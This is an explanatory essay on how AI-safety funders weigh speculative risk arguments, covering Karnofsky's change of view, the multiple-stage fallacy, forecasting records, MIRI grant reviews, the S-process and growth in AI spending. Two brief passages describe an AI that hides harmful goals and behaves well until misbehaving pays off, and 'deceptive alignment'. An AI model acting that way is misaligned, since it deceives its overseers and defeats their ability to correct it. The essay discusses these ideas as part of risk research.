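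His mistake was to discount only one of two speculative claims. He gave the institute's argument little weight because it was speculative, but gave a lot of weight to the idea that experts must have an answer. Cluster thinking, as he described it in 2014, would have limited the influence of both. Discounting the argument early also gave him little reason to investigate it. He heard it in 2007, began to think harder about it in 2011, mostly in his own time, and started the formal investigation in 2014, which changed his mind in about a year.

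Karnofsky did not think he had ignored the basic logic or committed an obvious fallacy, though he said others had learned more with similar effort and had rationally disagreed with him. He was also unsure that his new view was right. He had become much closer to the effective altruism movement and shared a house with Nick Beckstead, but he considered his changing social circle a fairly minor influence. A sceptic could still say he had exchanged one group's idea of normal for another's. His story shows that experts may be silent because they have never studied a question, but we cannot tell from it how often unpopular warnings are correct.

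### The multiple-stage fallacy

Karnofsky's complaint that the institute's scenario required too many assumptions is common in arguments about AI. Yudkowsky, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* (2016), warns that people can make almost any event look improbable by dividing it into enough steps. His example is the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump had to survive and gave each a 50% chance, which multiplies to about 1.6%. When Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of them. By Silver's estimates, he then had a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave him 74%. Trump went on to win the nomination.

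Yudkowsky describes three mistakes that produce such low totals. First, people may fail to imagine how much they would have learned by the time the earlier steps had come true. For example, a candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than anyone thought, so the remaining stages should look easier. People may also overlook other routes to the same result, or avoid probabilities close to 100%. Carlsmith later warned about these last two mistakes.

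Jeff Kaufman (2016) defends the approach in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, after Yudkowsky called his estimate of the chances of cryonics "ridiculous and egregious". He points out that his estimates already took the earlier steps into account. He had wanted cryonics to work, and had decided before calculating what probability would make him sign up. He adds that businesses routinely estimate how many customers will complete a purchase by multiplying the rates for each stage, and that this works better than guessing the total.

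Commenters on Yudkowsky's post disagreed about how often the mistakes occur. One noted that Kaufman gave only about a 3% chance that everything would go well up to and including long-term storage of the body. If it did, the most likely explanation might be that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would improve the odds of most later steps. Making such an adjustment properly for some 30 steps is very hard. Another quoted someone who had worked on the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting research programme, as saying that its top forecasters broke questions into stages all the time.

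Carlsmith's estimate of about 5% for an AI catastrophe, which multiplies the probabilities of six steps, led to the same dispute. Nate Soares, who also worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suspects in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that the format produced much of this low figure. If people are unsure and answer 50% at every step, they get 12.5% with three steps and about 1.6% with six. Soares argues that the result depends on whether catastrophe or survival has to satisfy a list of conditions. In his example, survival might require at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture. Probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% for these would give only a 22.5% chance of survival.

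Carlsmith replies that some claims do require many things to happen. If someone predicts that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, you should count every part of the prediction. He adds that Soares's three conditions for survival are not all strictly necessary, since a less competent research community might still solve an easy problem. In his original report, he warns that using very few steps in an argument can obscure how much has to happen.

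Both men also tried the argument with three steps. Carlsmith got about 5% again, but he had deliberately made his answers consistent, so this is weak evidence that the number of steps did not matter. Soares got 77% with three steps and about 69% with six. The format changed his answer by about eight percentage points, but his six-step answer was about 64 points above Carlsmith's, so most of their disagreement must come from their beliefs about AI. The format can matter more for other people, as it did for the superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's argument.

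Lists can also produce totals that are too high. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes how this happens when someone lists many alternative routes to an event. With 20 independent routes to catastrophe and a 5% chance for each, the chance that at least one occurs is 64%. If each figure should have been 1%, the correct total is 18%. To test for both errors, a funder can ask for the overall probability directly, then for the steps to catastrophe and the steps to safety. Large differences between the answers are a sign that none of them is robust.

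### How cautious forecasts of AI progress have fared

If cautious forecasters tend to expect too little change, their record should show it. The best test so far is the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament on existential risk. From June to October, 169 participants made and discussed forecasts in four stages. The tournament rewarded accurate forecasts and explanations that helped others forecast better. Participants made the last changes to their forecasts on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

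The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) scored the 38 questions that had resolved by the middle of that year. The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to the AI progress that actually occurred:

| AI result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
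|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The superforecasters were further off on every test, but the four results are closely related. A general advance in language models could have caused all of them, so they are much weaker evidence than four independent surprises would be.

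The same people expected too much change in climate technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram. The superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts. The superforecasters expected less change than the experts in both fields, which made them more accurate about climate technology and less accurate about AI. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

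A simple rule that predicted no change did at least as well as individual forecasters. The institute explains that many questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Predicting no change can therefore earn a good average score while missing the few large changes that matter most. By contrast, extrapolating current trends, which even the median forecast did not beat, can predict enormous change in a fast-moving field. An outside view of AI does not have to favour the status quo if the person using it considers the rate of progress.

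Alexander's 2026 review found that the underestimates have continued. The tournament's next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

### What errors about capabilities say about catastrophe

People who underestimated AI's abilities may still be right that a catastrophe is unlikely. Carlsmith's steps help explain why accuracy in the tournament was so weakly related to views on long-term risk. He gave a 65% chance that the relevant kind of AI would become possible by 2070. If we raise this to 100% and keep his other answers the same, the chance of catastrophe rises from about 5% to 7.9%. In the invented example, the research is then worth about 630 lives, still fewer than the 1,000 that the nets save.

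The disagreement between Carlsmith and Soares shows the same thing. If Carlsmith adopted Soares's 85% for the first step, his total would rise only to 6.7%. The rest of the gap to 69% comes from other questions, mainly whether safe systems are much harder to build than dangerous ones and whether people would contain the damage. High scores in mathematics provide little evidence on either question.

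But the speed of progress can affect these later steps. Carlsmith expects people to respond to early accidents by recalling products, passing laws and changing safety standards. If AI improves very quickly, they will have less time to do so. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel likewise put the risk much higher for rapid progress than for slow. Anyone whose low estimate relied on slow progress should therefore raise it, but someone who expected rapid progress and trusted people to respond well has much less reason to.

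Carlsmith's own figures show how uncertain the later steps are. When he entered low and high answers for all six steps, the total ranged from about 1% to 40%. He wrote that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood.

### When the limit should lift

A cluster thinker does not have to believe that an unprecedented event is very unlikely. According to the GiveWell essay, cluster thinking limits the influence of an uncertain argument without assigning the argument a tiny probability. A cluster thinker can put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% and still hesitate to base a large grant on that figure. The limit should rise as people investigate the argument and its conclusion holds up.

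Karnofsky's record supports this defence in one respect. Even when he was most critical of the Singularity Institute, he considered the wider cause promising. His 2012 critique called reducing global catastrophic risks "a relatively high-potential cause" and placed it on the agenda of GiveWell Labs. He advised donors who cared about it to set money aside for better opportunities. In the 2014 conversation with Muehlhauser and colleagues, he said that half of his team's brief investigations were about such risks, which suggests that he was open to funding unconventional causes. He later moved much further, telling the Dwarkesh Podcast that AI would more likely than not become able this century to do all the key tasks that people do to advance science and technology.

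The defence is weaker if robust evidence arrives too late. Carlsmith expects smaller failures to give some warning, but he also describes how a system with harmful goals might behave well long after people start to use it, because misbehaving openly would not yet be worth the risk. A funder that waits for clear proof might then get it only from the catastrophe. Requiring robust evidence is much safer for vaccines, where a trial can settle the question first.

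A funder can reduce this problem by setting a lower standard for investigating an idea than for spending heavily on it. Karnofsky drew much the same lesson in 2016. He would spend more time on important ideas that seemed strange, and would need less proof that experts had failed to engage with them. But he remained unwilling to bet on an idea he had not investigated thoroughly.

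## Weighing conflicting expert judgments on AI safety grants

Even a thorough investigation can leave a funder unsure which projects deserve money, because people who agree that AI risk matters often disagree about which work would reduce it. *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* reports how 50 people with experience in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, compared various goods with one extra technical researcher. The median answer was that a researcher was worth as much as $125,000 given to a good grantmaker, but answers varied widely. Based on the typical answers, moving US AI policy from the 50th to the 55th percentile of possible outcomes was worth about as much as 13 technical academics or 32.5 good explanatory videos. One commenter found this extremely implausible, and another would probably have chosen the videos.

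Funders have tried several procedures for turning conflicting expert judgments into grants. These procedures differ mainly in how much power they give to one person who disagrees with the rest.

### Twelve reviewers and $500,000

In 2016 Open Philanthropy had to decide how much to give the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Karnofsky had criticised in 2012. MIRI was working mainly on "agent foundations", mathematical research into how to design AI systems whose reasoning people can rely on. Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for five of its best recent results. Four were about assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too much computation to check. The fifth was about how a system can reason reliably about systems like itself.

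Four technical advisers, seven computer science professors and a graduate student reviewed the written papers. Daniel Dewey, the programme officer for AI risk, also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research. Staff and advisers then met for a day to compare impressions. With one notable exception, reviewers found the papers technically difficult but unimpressive. The advisers' discussion suggested that an intelligent graduate student working without supervision might produce about the same total output in one to three years. The advisers also doubted that the research would help much, especially if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

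Paul Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these questions longest, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work. Open Philanthropy accepted that he might understand the problem better. But in a field this small, the people who know most about a project often have ties to it, and Christiano had worked with MIRI. That was one reason Open Philanthropy asked for papers by newer staff.

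MIRI had predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress, because the reviewers lacked time for enough discussion. If that was right, their reaction was weak evidence. Suppose reviewers would be unimpressed 80% of the time if MIRI had made no progress, and 75% of the time if it had. A funder who initially put the chance of real progress at 50% would then lower it only to 48%. The advisers' doubts about relevance are harder to dismiss this way, because they were about the research's aims rather than the quality of its proofs.

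Open Philanthropy decided against giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers, and gave it $500,000 instead. It still made a grant because the reviewers might be wrong and few other funders would support such unusual work. It also credited MIRI with bringing new people into the field and with describing the problem of giving AI systems the right values as early as 2001, when hardly anyone else was discussing it in depth. Another reason was that MIRI's senior staff had spent a lot of time on the review.

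This was close to cluster thinking in practice, because a negative verdict on the research did not cancel the other reasons for the grant. But the method did not determine the size of the grant, and another funder could accept the same reasons and choose a very different amount. Open Philanthropy thought any figure from zero to $1.5 million a year was defensible, and settled on one that it felt would signal its attitude accurately.

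### One enthusiastic reviewer

A year later, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, 2.5 times as much per year as before, partly because of one more expert opinion. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) describes a very positive review of MIRI's work on "logical induction", a method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. The reviewer was a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation and an interest in AI safety. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody with comparable credentials who was as excited about the research.

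The funder was still sceptical of the research, on balance, after hearing from its advisers. But the new review gave much firmer support to a more limited claim, that the research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". That claim matters more than the average opinion to a funder that expects most of its grants to fail.

A funder who keeps asking for reviews will eventually find an enthusiast, even for mediocre work. If each qualified reviewer has a 10% chance of being greatly impressed by such work, there is about a 75% chance that at least one of 13 will be. However, the new reviewer assessed the logical induction result, which was unpublished in 2016 and which only Dewey and Christiano had reviewed at the time. Open Philanthropy said that it would not generally give another laboratory a comparable grant for this reason alone. It was also less worried about appearing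 to endorse MIRI, because it had since made several other grants in the field.

### A committee that averaged its votes

From 2019, a committee set the size of MIRI's grants. Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* (2019) explains that staff and trusted outside advisers read material from several organisations, discussed it, and each voted on how to divide a fixed budget, with the option of saving some of it. Each grant was the average of their votes.

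Suppose five committee members have $10 million to divide, and they vote to give one organisation $0, $1 million, $1 million, $2 million and $6 million. The organisation gets the average, $2 million, although three of the five wanted to give it less. No member can vote for more than the whole budget, so each can change the result by at most a fifth of the budget. An argument about trillions of future people might persuade a member to vote for the full $10 million, but it could not raise that member's influence above this limit. Open Philanthropy chose averages over majority or consensus decisions to leave room for individual judgment.

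Averaging the amounts that members propose has two weaknesses. A member who thinks $2 million is right, and expects the other four to vote for $1 million each, can bring the average to $2 million by asking for $6 million. The average can also satisfy nobody. If half the members think a project needs $4 million and the rest think it is worthless, a grant of $2 million may be too small to do the work and too large for the sceptics.

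The committee set the last two amounts below. The table covers MIRI's general support, which came to $14.6 million over the four grants.

| Year | Amount | Period | Who set the amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | One year | Staff, after the reviews |
| 2017 | $3,750,000 | Three years | Staff, after the new endorsement |
| 2019 | $2,652,500 | Two years | Committee |
| 2020 | $7,703,750 | Two years | Committee |

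Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019) notes that this grant supplemented the 2017 funding and includes an addition made in November. MIRI (2020) calculated that the last grant, plus what remained of the previous one, came to $4.38 million a year, or roughly 60% of its expected budget. Ben Delo, co-founder of a cryptocurrency trading platform, provided $1.46 million of the last grant.

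MIRI was therefore getting almost three times the annual sum that Open Philanthropy had rejected in 2016. Yet in 2020 Open Philanthropy still saw the basic pros and cons of funding MIRI much as it had before. Part of the increase reflects growth in MIRI's budget, from about $2 million a year to about $7.3 million. But Open Philanthropy's share of that budget had also risen, from about a quarter to well over half. The grant pages do not give individual votes, so outsiders cannot tell whether the whole committee had come to view MIRI more favourably or a few members strongly favoured it.

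Open Philanthropy acknowledged these limits. It had struggled to choose the right size for each grant, and thought other donors sometimes overestimated how deep its investigations were. It ended the committee in February 2022 and gave the work to two of its teams.

### The 50/40/10 rule

For most other grants, Open Philanthropy relied on one programme officer who knew the field. The officer wrote up the case for a grant, including the best argument against it and some predictions with probabilities, and Karnofsky and Cari Tuna decided whether to approve it. They wanted few people to have a veto, because an expert may see value in a project that is hard to explain to others. But they were not certain they had always hired the right experts.

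Karnofsky described their compromise to Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *The world’s most intellectual foundation is hiring*. It divided each officer's grants into three parts, measured in dollars:

- For 50% of the money, the approvers had to be convinced that the grants were good, and be able to defend them.
- For another 40%, they only had to see how they might be convinced if they knew more.
- For the last 10%, the officer could send a short email, and the grant went ahead if nobody objected within 24 hours. The approvers looked only for serious warning signs.

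An officer with $20 million to spend would therefore need to convince them about $10 million of it. Another $8 million could go to projects they found merely reasonable, and $2 million to projects they did not have to believe in.

The rule protects an unusual judgment without requiring anyone to prove it correct, but it does much less to reveal bad judgment. An officer may prefer a familiar kind of work, such as promoting vegan diets instead of persuading companies to treat animals better, and the approvers may not notice. Karnofsky worried even more that officers would hear too little criticism, because almost everyone who advises them wants money from them now or might want it later. Because the shares are measured in dollars, one large, uncontroversial grant also makes room for an equal amount of grants that the approvers doubt.

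### The S-process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, financed mainly by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, gives individual judgment still more power. In its "S-process", several evaluators, called recommenders, each state how valuable another dollar would be to each applicant at every level of funding (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). A program then takes turns on the evaluators' behalf, each time giving some money to the applicant for which that evaluator values another dollar most. The evaluators discuss their disagreements and can revise their figures until the last meeting ends.

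In an invented example, Ada and Ben have $400,000 to divide, in grants of $100,000, between a group that studies the theory of safe AI and a group that tests existing models. Ada rates the first grant to the theory group at 9 and the first grant to the testing group at 6. Ben rates the first testing grant at 10 and sees no value in funding theory. Each positive rating falls by 1 for every $100,000 the group has already received, no matter who recommended the grant.

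| Turn | Value of more money for theory | Value of more money for testing | $100,000 goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 9 | 6 | Theory |
| Ben | 0 | 10 | Testing |
| Ada | 8 | 5 | Theory |
| Ben | 0 | 9 | Testing |

Each group gets $200,000. If the program averaged the two evaluators' figures instead, theory would start at 4.5 and testing at 8. Testing would fall to 7, 6 and then 5 as it received money, but it would stay ahead of theory and get the full $400,000. Theory would get nothing because Ben is indifferent to it, even though Ada is enthusiastic.

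Taking turns also avoids the need for an exchange rate between the evaluators. If Ada doubled all her numbers, her ranking and the grants would stay the same. An average would depend on whose numbers were larger unless someone adjusted them first.

But an evaluator can still gain by misstating a preference. Suppose Ada actually values the first $100,000 for testing at 10 and the first $100,000 for theory at 9.5. If she says so, she funds testing on her first turn and theory on her second, and testing ends up with $300,000. If she pretends that testing is worth little, Ben will still give it $200,000 and she can give theory the rest. By her real values this is slightly better, because the second $100,000 for theory is worth 8.5 to her, while the third $100,000 for testing is worth only 8.

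The funder also has to decide which evaluators to trust. Tallinn states how valuable it is to let each one direct another dollar, and he can adjust the final grants. The unanswerable question of which AI experts to trust therefore comes up again with evaluators, but the funder can trust several of them to different degrees and does not have to pick one.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund says that its system favours projects that at least one evaluator is excited about, and that its grants do not represent the group's average opinion. It puts an asterisk beside a grant for each evaluator who wants to disown it publicly. In the fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024), the Charter Cities Institute has two asterisks beside its $119,000, all of which came from one group of three evaluators. The method's main danger is that it lets the most optimistic evaluator decide even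 when a project might do harm, and not merely waste money.

In 2024 the Survival and Flourishing Fund added an artificial evaluator that uses the average of all the evaluators' figures. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) shows how much the average can differ from individual evaluators' judgments. Twelve evaluators worked in three groups, the Main, Freedom and Fairness tracks, and the fund recommended $34.33 million in total. Of the $1,607,000 recommended for MIRI, $1,561,000 came from the three Freedom evaluators and none came from the average. FAR AI, another AI safety research organisation, got $919,000, of which $676,000 came from the average.

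A large grant from one source makes further money less valuable, so MIRI might have received nothing under the average in 2025 only because the Freedom evaluators had already provided so much. That explanation does not fit 2024 well, when MIRI got just $54,000, all from the Freedom track, and again received nothing under the average. Nine years after Open Philanthropy's review, MIRI still depended on a few people who rated it far above the average. Most of its 2025 money also depended on matching donations from others, which gave people outside the process some say.

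The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to distribute $20 million to $40 million through its 2026 rounds, with recommendations due during the autumn.

### Paying people to change the funder's mind

None of these procedures tests whether the funder's basic view of AI risk is right. Open Philanthropy had tried to examine that view through its own research. In its review of 2019, which Gertler (2020) reposted in *Open Philanthropy*, the organisation said these "worldview investigations" were much harder than expected. Each question drew on several fields, and the analysts knew they would never become real experts in any of them.

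In 2023 it invited outsiders to try. Open Philanthropy (2023) offered $225,000 in its AI Worldviews Contest for essays on one of two questions:

1. What is the probability that someone will develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 1 January 2043?
2. If someone develops AGI by 2070, what is the probability that humanity will suffer an existential catastrophe because it loses control of such a system?

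There were two prizes each of $50,000, $37,500 and $25,000. Judges gave 67% of the weight to how far an essay changed their beliefs, and 33% to how well it clarified the ideas behind them. The panel was anonymous so that nobody could tailor an essay to one judge's opinions. It included staff from both the long-termist team and the global health team.

Before the contest, panellists' answers ranged from about 10% to 45% on the first question and from about 5% to 50% on the second. So even within one organisation, estimates of the chance of catastrophe differed by a factor of ten. In the invented example, if AGI arrives by 2070, the research grant is worth 400 lives by the least worried panellist's estimate and 4,000 by the most worried panellist's, compared with 1,000 for the malaria nets.

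Schukraft (2023) reported in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that the contest received 135 entries. Most winners argued that advanced AI would arrive later, or be less dangerous, than many people at Open Philanthropy believed. One first prize went to an essay claiming that financial markets did not expect such AI within 30 years. A second prize went to an essay that put the chance of "deceptive alignment", in which an AI only pretends to share its makers' goals, below 1% by default.

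Open Philanthropy also gave $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for its report on the 2022 tournament, which Schukraft called "the best recent challenge to our AI worldview". Superforecasters in the tournament put the risk of extinction far lower than the experts did.

It is unclear whether the contest changed the funder's views. Schukraft gave no revised probabilities, and said that the judges did not endorse every conclusion and that a different panel might reasonably have chosen other winners. An essay could also win by clarifying a question without changing anyone's estimate. Since the judges had to consider how much each essay had changed their beliefs, Open Philanthropy could have published their credences before and after. This would have shown whether paying for criticism had any effect, though not who was right.

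### Two people and twelve days

Coefficient Giving consulted 12 reviewers in 2016 before giving MIRI $500,000, but by 2026 speed had become a much higher priority. In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of the organisation's work in those areas explains that transformative AI may arrive within a few years and that staff time, not money, is the main limit on grants. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the lead investigator. Twelve days after its first conversation with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, the organisation approved an initial $10 million to help him set up an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety.

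Suppose an unusual but excellent project has a 30% chance of convincing each competent grantmaker, and a bad project has a 5% chance. If the grantmakers judge independently, the chances of approval depend on the approval rule as follows.

| Who has to be convinced | Excellent project approved | Bad project approved |
|---|---|---|
| All of three people | 2.7% | 0.01% |
| Both of two people | 9% | 0.25% |
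| One person, with no second opinion | 30% | 5% |
| At least one of three people | 66% | 14% |

Requiring two approvals instead of three more than triples the chance that the excellent project is funded, and bad projects still rarely pass. The S-process is closer to the last row, where most of the excellent projects pass but the rule also lets through many more bad ones. In practice, the second person usually hears about a project from the first, so their judgments are not independent and the second approval is a weaker check than it appears in the table.

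Faster approval makes most sense when delay would do serious harm and a mistaken grant would do little. If transformative AI is three years away, a six-month investigation uses up a sixth of the time in which a project could help. The case is weaker for a project that could speed up dangerous research or discredit the field, because refusing to renew the grant would not undo the damage.

### A team for short timelines

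Coefficient Giving also has a team, which Claire Zabel launched in 2025, to work out what to do if transformative AI arrives within the next few years. Its other AI teams each cover a theme and hedge across different arrival dates.

Advisers who disagree only about facts should pool their estimates, so those who believe in short timelines should not get a separate bucket of money. But a funder with one shared estimate still has good reason to prepare for AI arriving at different times. Suppose it gives a 30% chance to transformative AI within a few years. Some work helps only in that case and some only if AI arrives later, and the two kinds are equally valuable when they help. If ten times the money does twice the good, as in the earlier calculations, the funder should spend about 23% on work that helps only if AI arrives soon. If it put the chance at 50%, it should spend half.

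The split doesn't require anyone on the short-timelines team to be sure that AI will arrive soon. It depends on how probable that is and on diminishing returns, so it is an ordinary hedge within one worldview.

### Does individual conviction replace diversification?

The S-process and the 50/40/10 rule both let one person fund a project that others doubt. This diversifies spending across rival judgments, as worldview diversification does across rival sets of values. Tallinn's evaluators resemble the representatives in Lloyd's property rights approach, who each spend their own share.

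Relying on grantmakers' conviction doesn't diversify a portfolio if the grantmakers all think alike. Ten grantmakers who read the same arguments and were hired by the same managers may make ten confident bets that fail for the same reason. Coefficient Giving has more protection against this than a funder that cares only about AI, because it reserves shares of its budget for other worldviews. Those shares protect its work on global health and animals from a mistake about AI, but they don't diversify the AI grants themselves.

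Coefficient Giving now favours large bets from the start where its conviction is high, which makes it more important whether its grantmakers would choose differently from one another. Such bets suit a team whose members would back different projects, and are much riskier for one whose members would all back the same few. The number of people who sign a grant is a poor guide to which kind of team a funder has. Coefficient Giving could find out by asking grantmakers who did not work on a large grant to record, before they learn the decision, whether they would have refused it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund already publishes some disagreement of this kind, which it marks with asterisks.

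## What diversification did to the amount spent on AI safety

Coefficient Giving's AI budget began with a single $1.2 million grant in 2015 and was on course to pass $1 billion in 2026, and the way it judges AI grants matters more as that budget grows. Worldview diversification was official policy for most of those years, but it may explain only part of the increase, because AI was also improving quickly and the donors had more to give.

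### From one grant to a billion dollars

The first grant went to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on dangers from powerful technologies, in August 2015, according to Longterm Wiki's *Future of Life Institute*. By 2017 AI was one of Open Philanthropy's largest causes. Karnofsky's *Our Progress in 2017 and Plans for 2018* reports about $40 million in AI grants that year. OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory, received $30 million of this, and three grants for technical safety research came to another $6.5 million. Karnofsky's figures for all causes add up to roughly $232 million, so AI received 17% of the total, or 5% if the OpenAI grant is excluded.

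Later figures are harder to compare because they cover different things. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* covers published grants for reducing risks from advanced AI. By that count, Open Philanthropy had spent $336 million on AI safety by the end of 2024, about 12% of everything it had given, and only $46 million in 2023. Coefficient Giving has published higher figures for its work on technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (which includes training people and supporting new organisations). Berger (2025), in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, warned that the public database also generally leaves out money from donors other than Good Ventures.

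*Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* (Moore, 2026) estimates total giving at about $650 million a year from 2022 and about $1 billion in 2025. The table combines those totals with the funder's own figures for AI and biosecurity.

| Year | AI | AI and biosecurity | All giving | AI's share | Share for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $40 million | $55 million | $232 million | 17% | 24% |
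| 2024 | $168 million | $198 million | $650 million | 26% | 30% |
| 2025 | $351 million | $416 million | $1 billion | 35% | 42% |
| 2026, expected | Over $1 billion | Over $1.15 billion | At least $2.25 billion | Roughly 44% | Roughly half |

The total for 2026 is a minimum because it includes only AI, biosecurity grants up to September, $1 billion for GiveWell's recommendations, and about $100 million for animal welfare, roughly what that cause received in 2025. Even so, it is higher than the $2 billion that Smith reports Coefficient Giving was on track to give away, possibly because some of the money Coefficient Giving committed in 2026 is for later years.

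The largest AI safety grant is $160 million, four times the whole AI budget for 2017. It went to Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that will do rigorous research on alignment. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to AI work in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its grantmakers also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress.

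### The expectation of 50%

In its 2018 plan, Open Philanthropy expected long-termist work to get at least half of all available capital. Yearly spending took a long time to reach that share. AI and biosecurity, which make up most of this work, received 30% of the money in 2024. Moore estimates that about half of the 2025 money went to global catastrophic risks, a slightly broader category than long-termism.

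The plan was about capital, however, and a cause can receive a low share of yearly spending while holding a high share of capital. Suppose a funder reserves half of its $10 billion for long-termist work, then spends $600 million a year for seven years, 30% of it on that work. Ignoring investment returns, it has spent $1.26 billion of the long-termist half and $2.94 billion of the other half. The money still reserved for long-termist work is then 64% of what remains.

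Open Philanthropy did something like this. Karnofsky explained in *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019* that it chose to hold more money in reserve instead of expanding budgets while it was still unsure how to compare causes. He had also found that long-termist work was generally less ready to absorb money than near-termist work. Open Philanthropy's largest AI grant of 2018 was a five-year grant to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre at Georgetown University.

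If the 2018 plan still applied, long-termist work should now be getting well over half of each year's money to catch up. It was getting roughly half in 2026, partly because global health grew so much. The organisation has since changed how it sets shares, and outsiders do not know how the donors will divide their remaining capital, so nobody can yet say whether the original expectation will come true.

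### What happened to the other causes

In December 2025 Coefficient Giving set aside $175 million for GiveWell's recommendations in 2026. Seven months later it raised the figure to $1 billion. This nearly doubled the total it had committed to those recommendations over the previous decade, according to Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026). The $1 billion was about as much as GiveWell expected to grant in total in 2026. In 2025 GiveWell had committed $418 million from all its donors, according to its *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026).

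Before this increase, the share of the budget going to GiveWell's recommendations had been falling. They received about $90 million in 2017, or 39% of the money. The following year, Coefficient Giving planned $64 million for GiveWell's top charities, on the assumption that 10% of its capital would eventually go to straightforward charity. In 2024 it directed $87 million to GiveWell-recommended charities, about 13% of its giving. Global health as a whole did better because the organisation also funded other work, such as vaccine research and preventing lead poisoning.

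The share going to farm animal welfare was much steadier. It received about $20 million in 2017, or 9% of the money, and about five times as much in 2025, or roughly 10%. Coefficient Giving said in September 2026 that it was significantly increasing its giving to animal welfare that year, but did not say by how much.

*Historical EA funding data* (2025), an analysis of grants by several funders connected with effective altruism, first suggested that AI had taken money from other causes. It withdrew some of its early conclusions after readers pointed out missing data, including perhaps half of Open Philanthropy's 2025 spending on catastrophic risks. One reader calculated from the same data that long-termist funding fell by 13% after inflation between 2022 and 2024, more than global health funding (9%) but less than animal welfare funding (23%). By 2026 Coefficient Giving was increasing its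 funding for all three causes, so none of them had to shrink to make room for AI, though they might have grown faster without it.

### What caused the growth in AI spending

The AI budget rose about sixfold between 2024 and 2026, from $168 million to $1 billion. Diversification was already the policy in 2024, so it cannot explain the rise by itself. If AI had kept its 2024 share of 26%, it would have received about $580 million of the $2.25 billion total in 2026. The larger total budget therefore accounts for about half of the increase, and AI's larger share accounts for the rest.

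The total grew partly because the main donors had more money. In December 2025, Coefficient Giving (2025) reported that Good Ventures' available assets had risen by about 50% in roughly two years and that it wanted to give faster. By July 2026, Coefficient Giving also expected much more money from Good Ventures and other funders, which made it more willing to spend faster, as Good Ventures had long preferred.

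AI's growing share has different causes. The head of AI and biosecurity grantmaking gives shorter timelines as the first reason for urgency, citing rapid progress in AI, coding agents, AI companies' revenue and personal experience with the systems. There were also more projects to fund. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Berger explains that better AI models had made safety experiments easier. By early 2025 the field had useful lines of research but lacked money and people. The technical safety team invited proposals and simplified its approval process. In 2025 it made over 200 grants totaling $157 million, up from $46 million the year before.

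These reasons would have led a funder devoted entirely to AI to spend more as well. They also took effect quickly. In his letter of March 2026, Berger warned that AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, because helping to create new organisations takes a lot of staff time. Six months later, his organisation expected AI giving to almost triple. The budget for GiveWell's recommendations rose nearly sixfold in seven months. Anyone's confidence in a worldview is unlikely to have changed that much so quickly. New opportunities and expectations about future money are much more likely explanations.

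Diversification better explains the early grants. In Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, Cari Tuna says that for most of her time in philanthropy her heart was in global health. She was glad that colleagues worked on AI safety but did not fully share their sense of urgency. Berger also doubted at first that the work was as important or as tractable as his colleagues thought. If either of them had given all the money to their favourite cause, AI safety would probably have received much less.

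But Tuna mainly credits trust in the people who knew the subject best. A funder can delegate decisions to trusted experts without dividing its budget between worldviews. The first AI grant also came more than a year before Karnofsky published his argument for worldview diversification, so he was defending something the organisation was already doing. Karnofsky's change of mind about AI was important too, since he ran the organisation and could argue for the grants.

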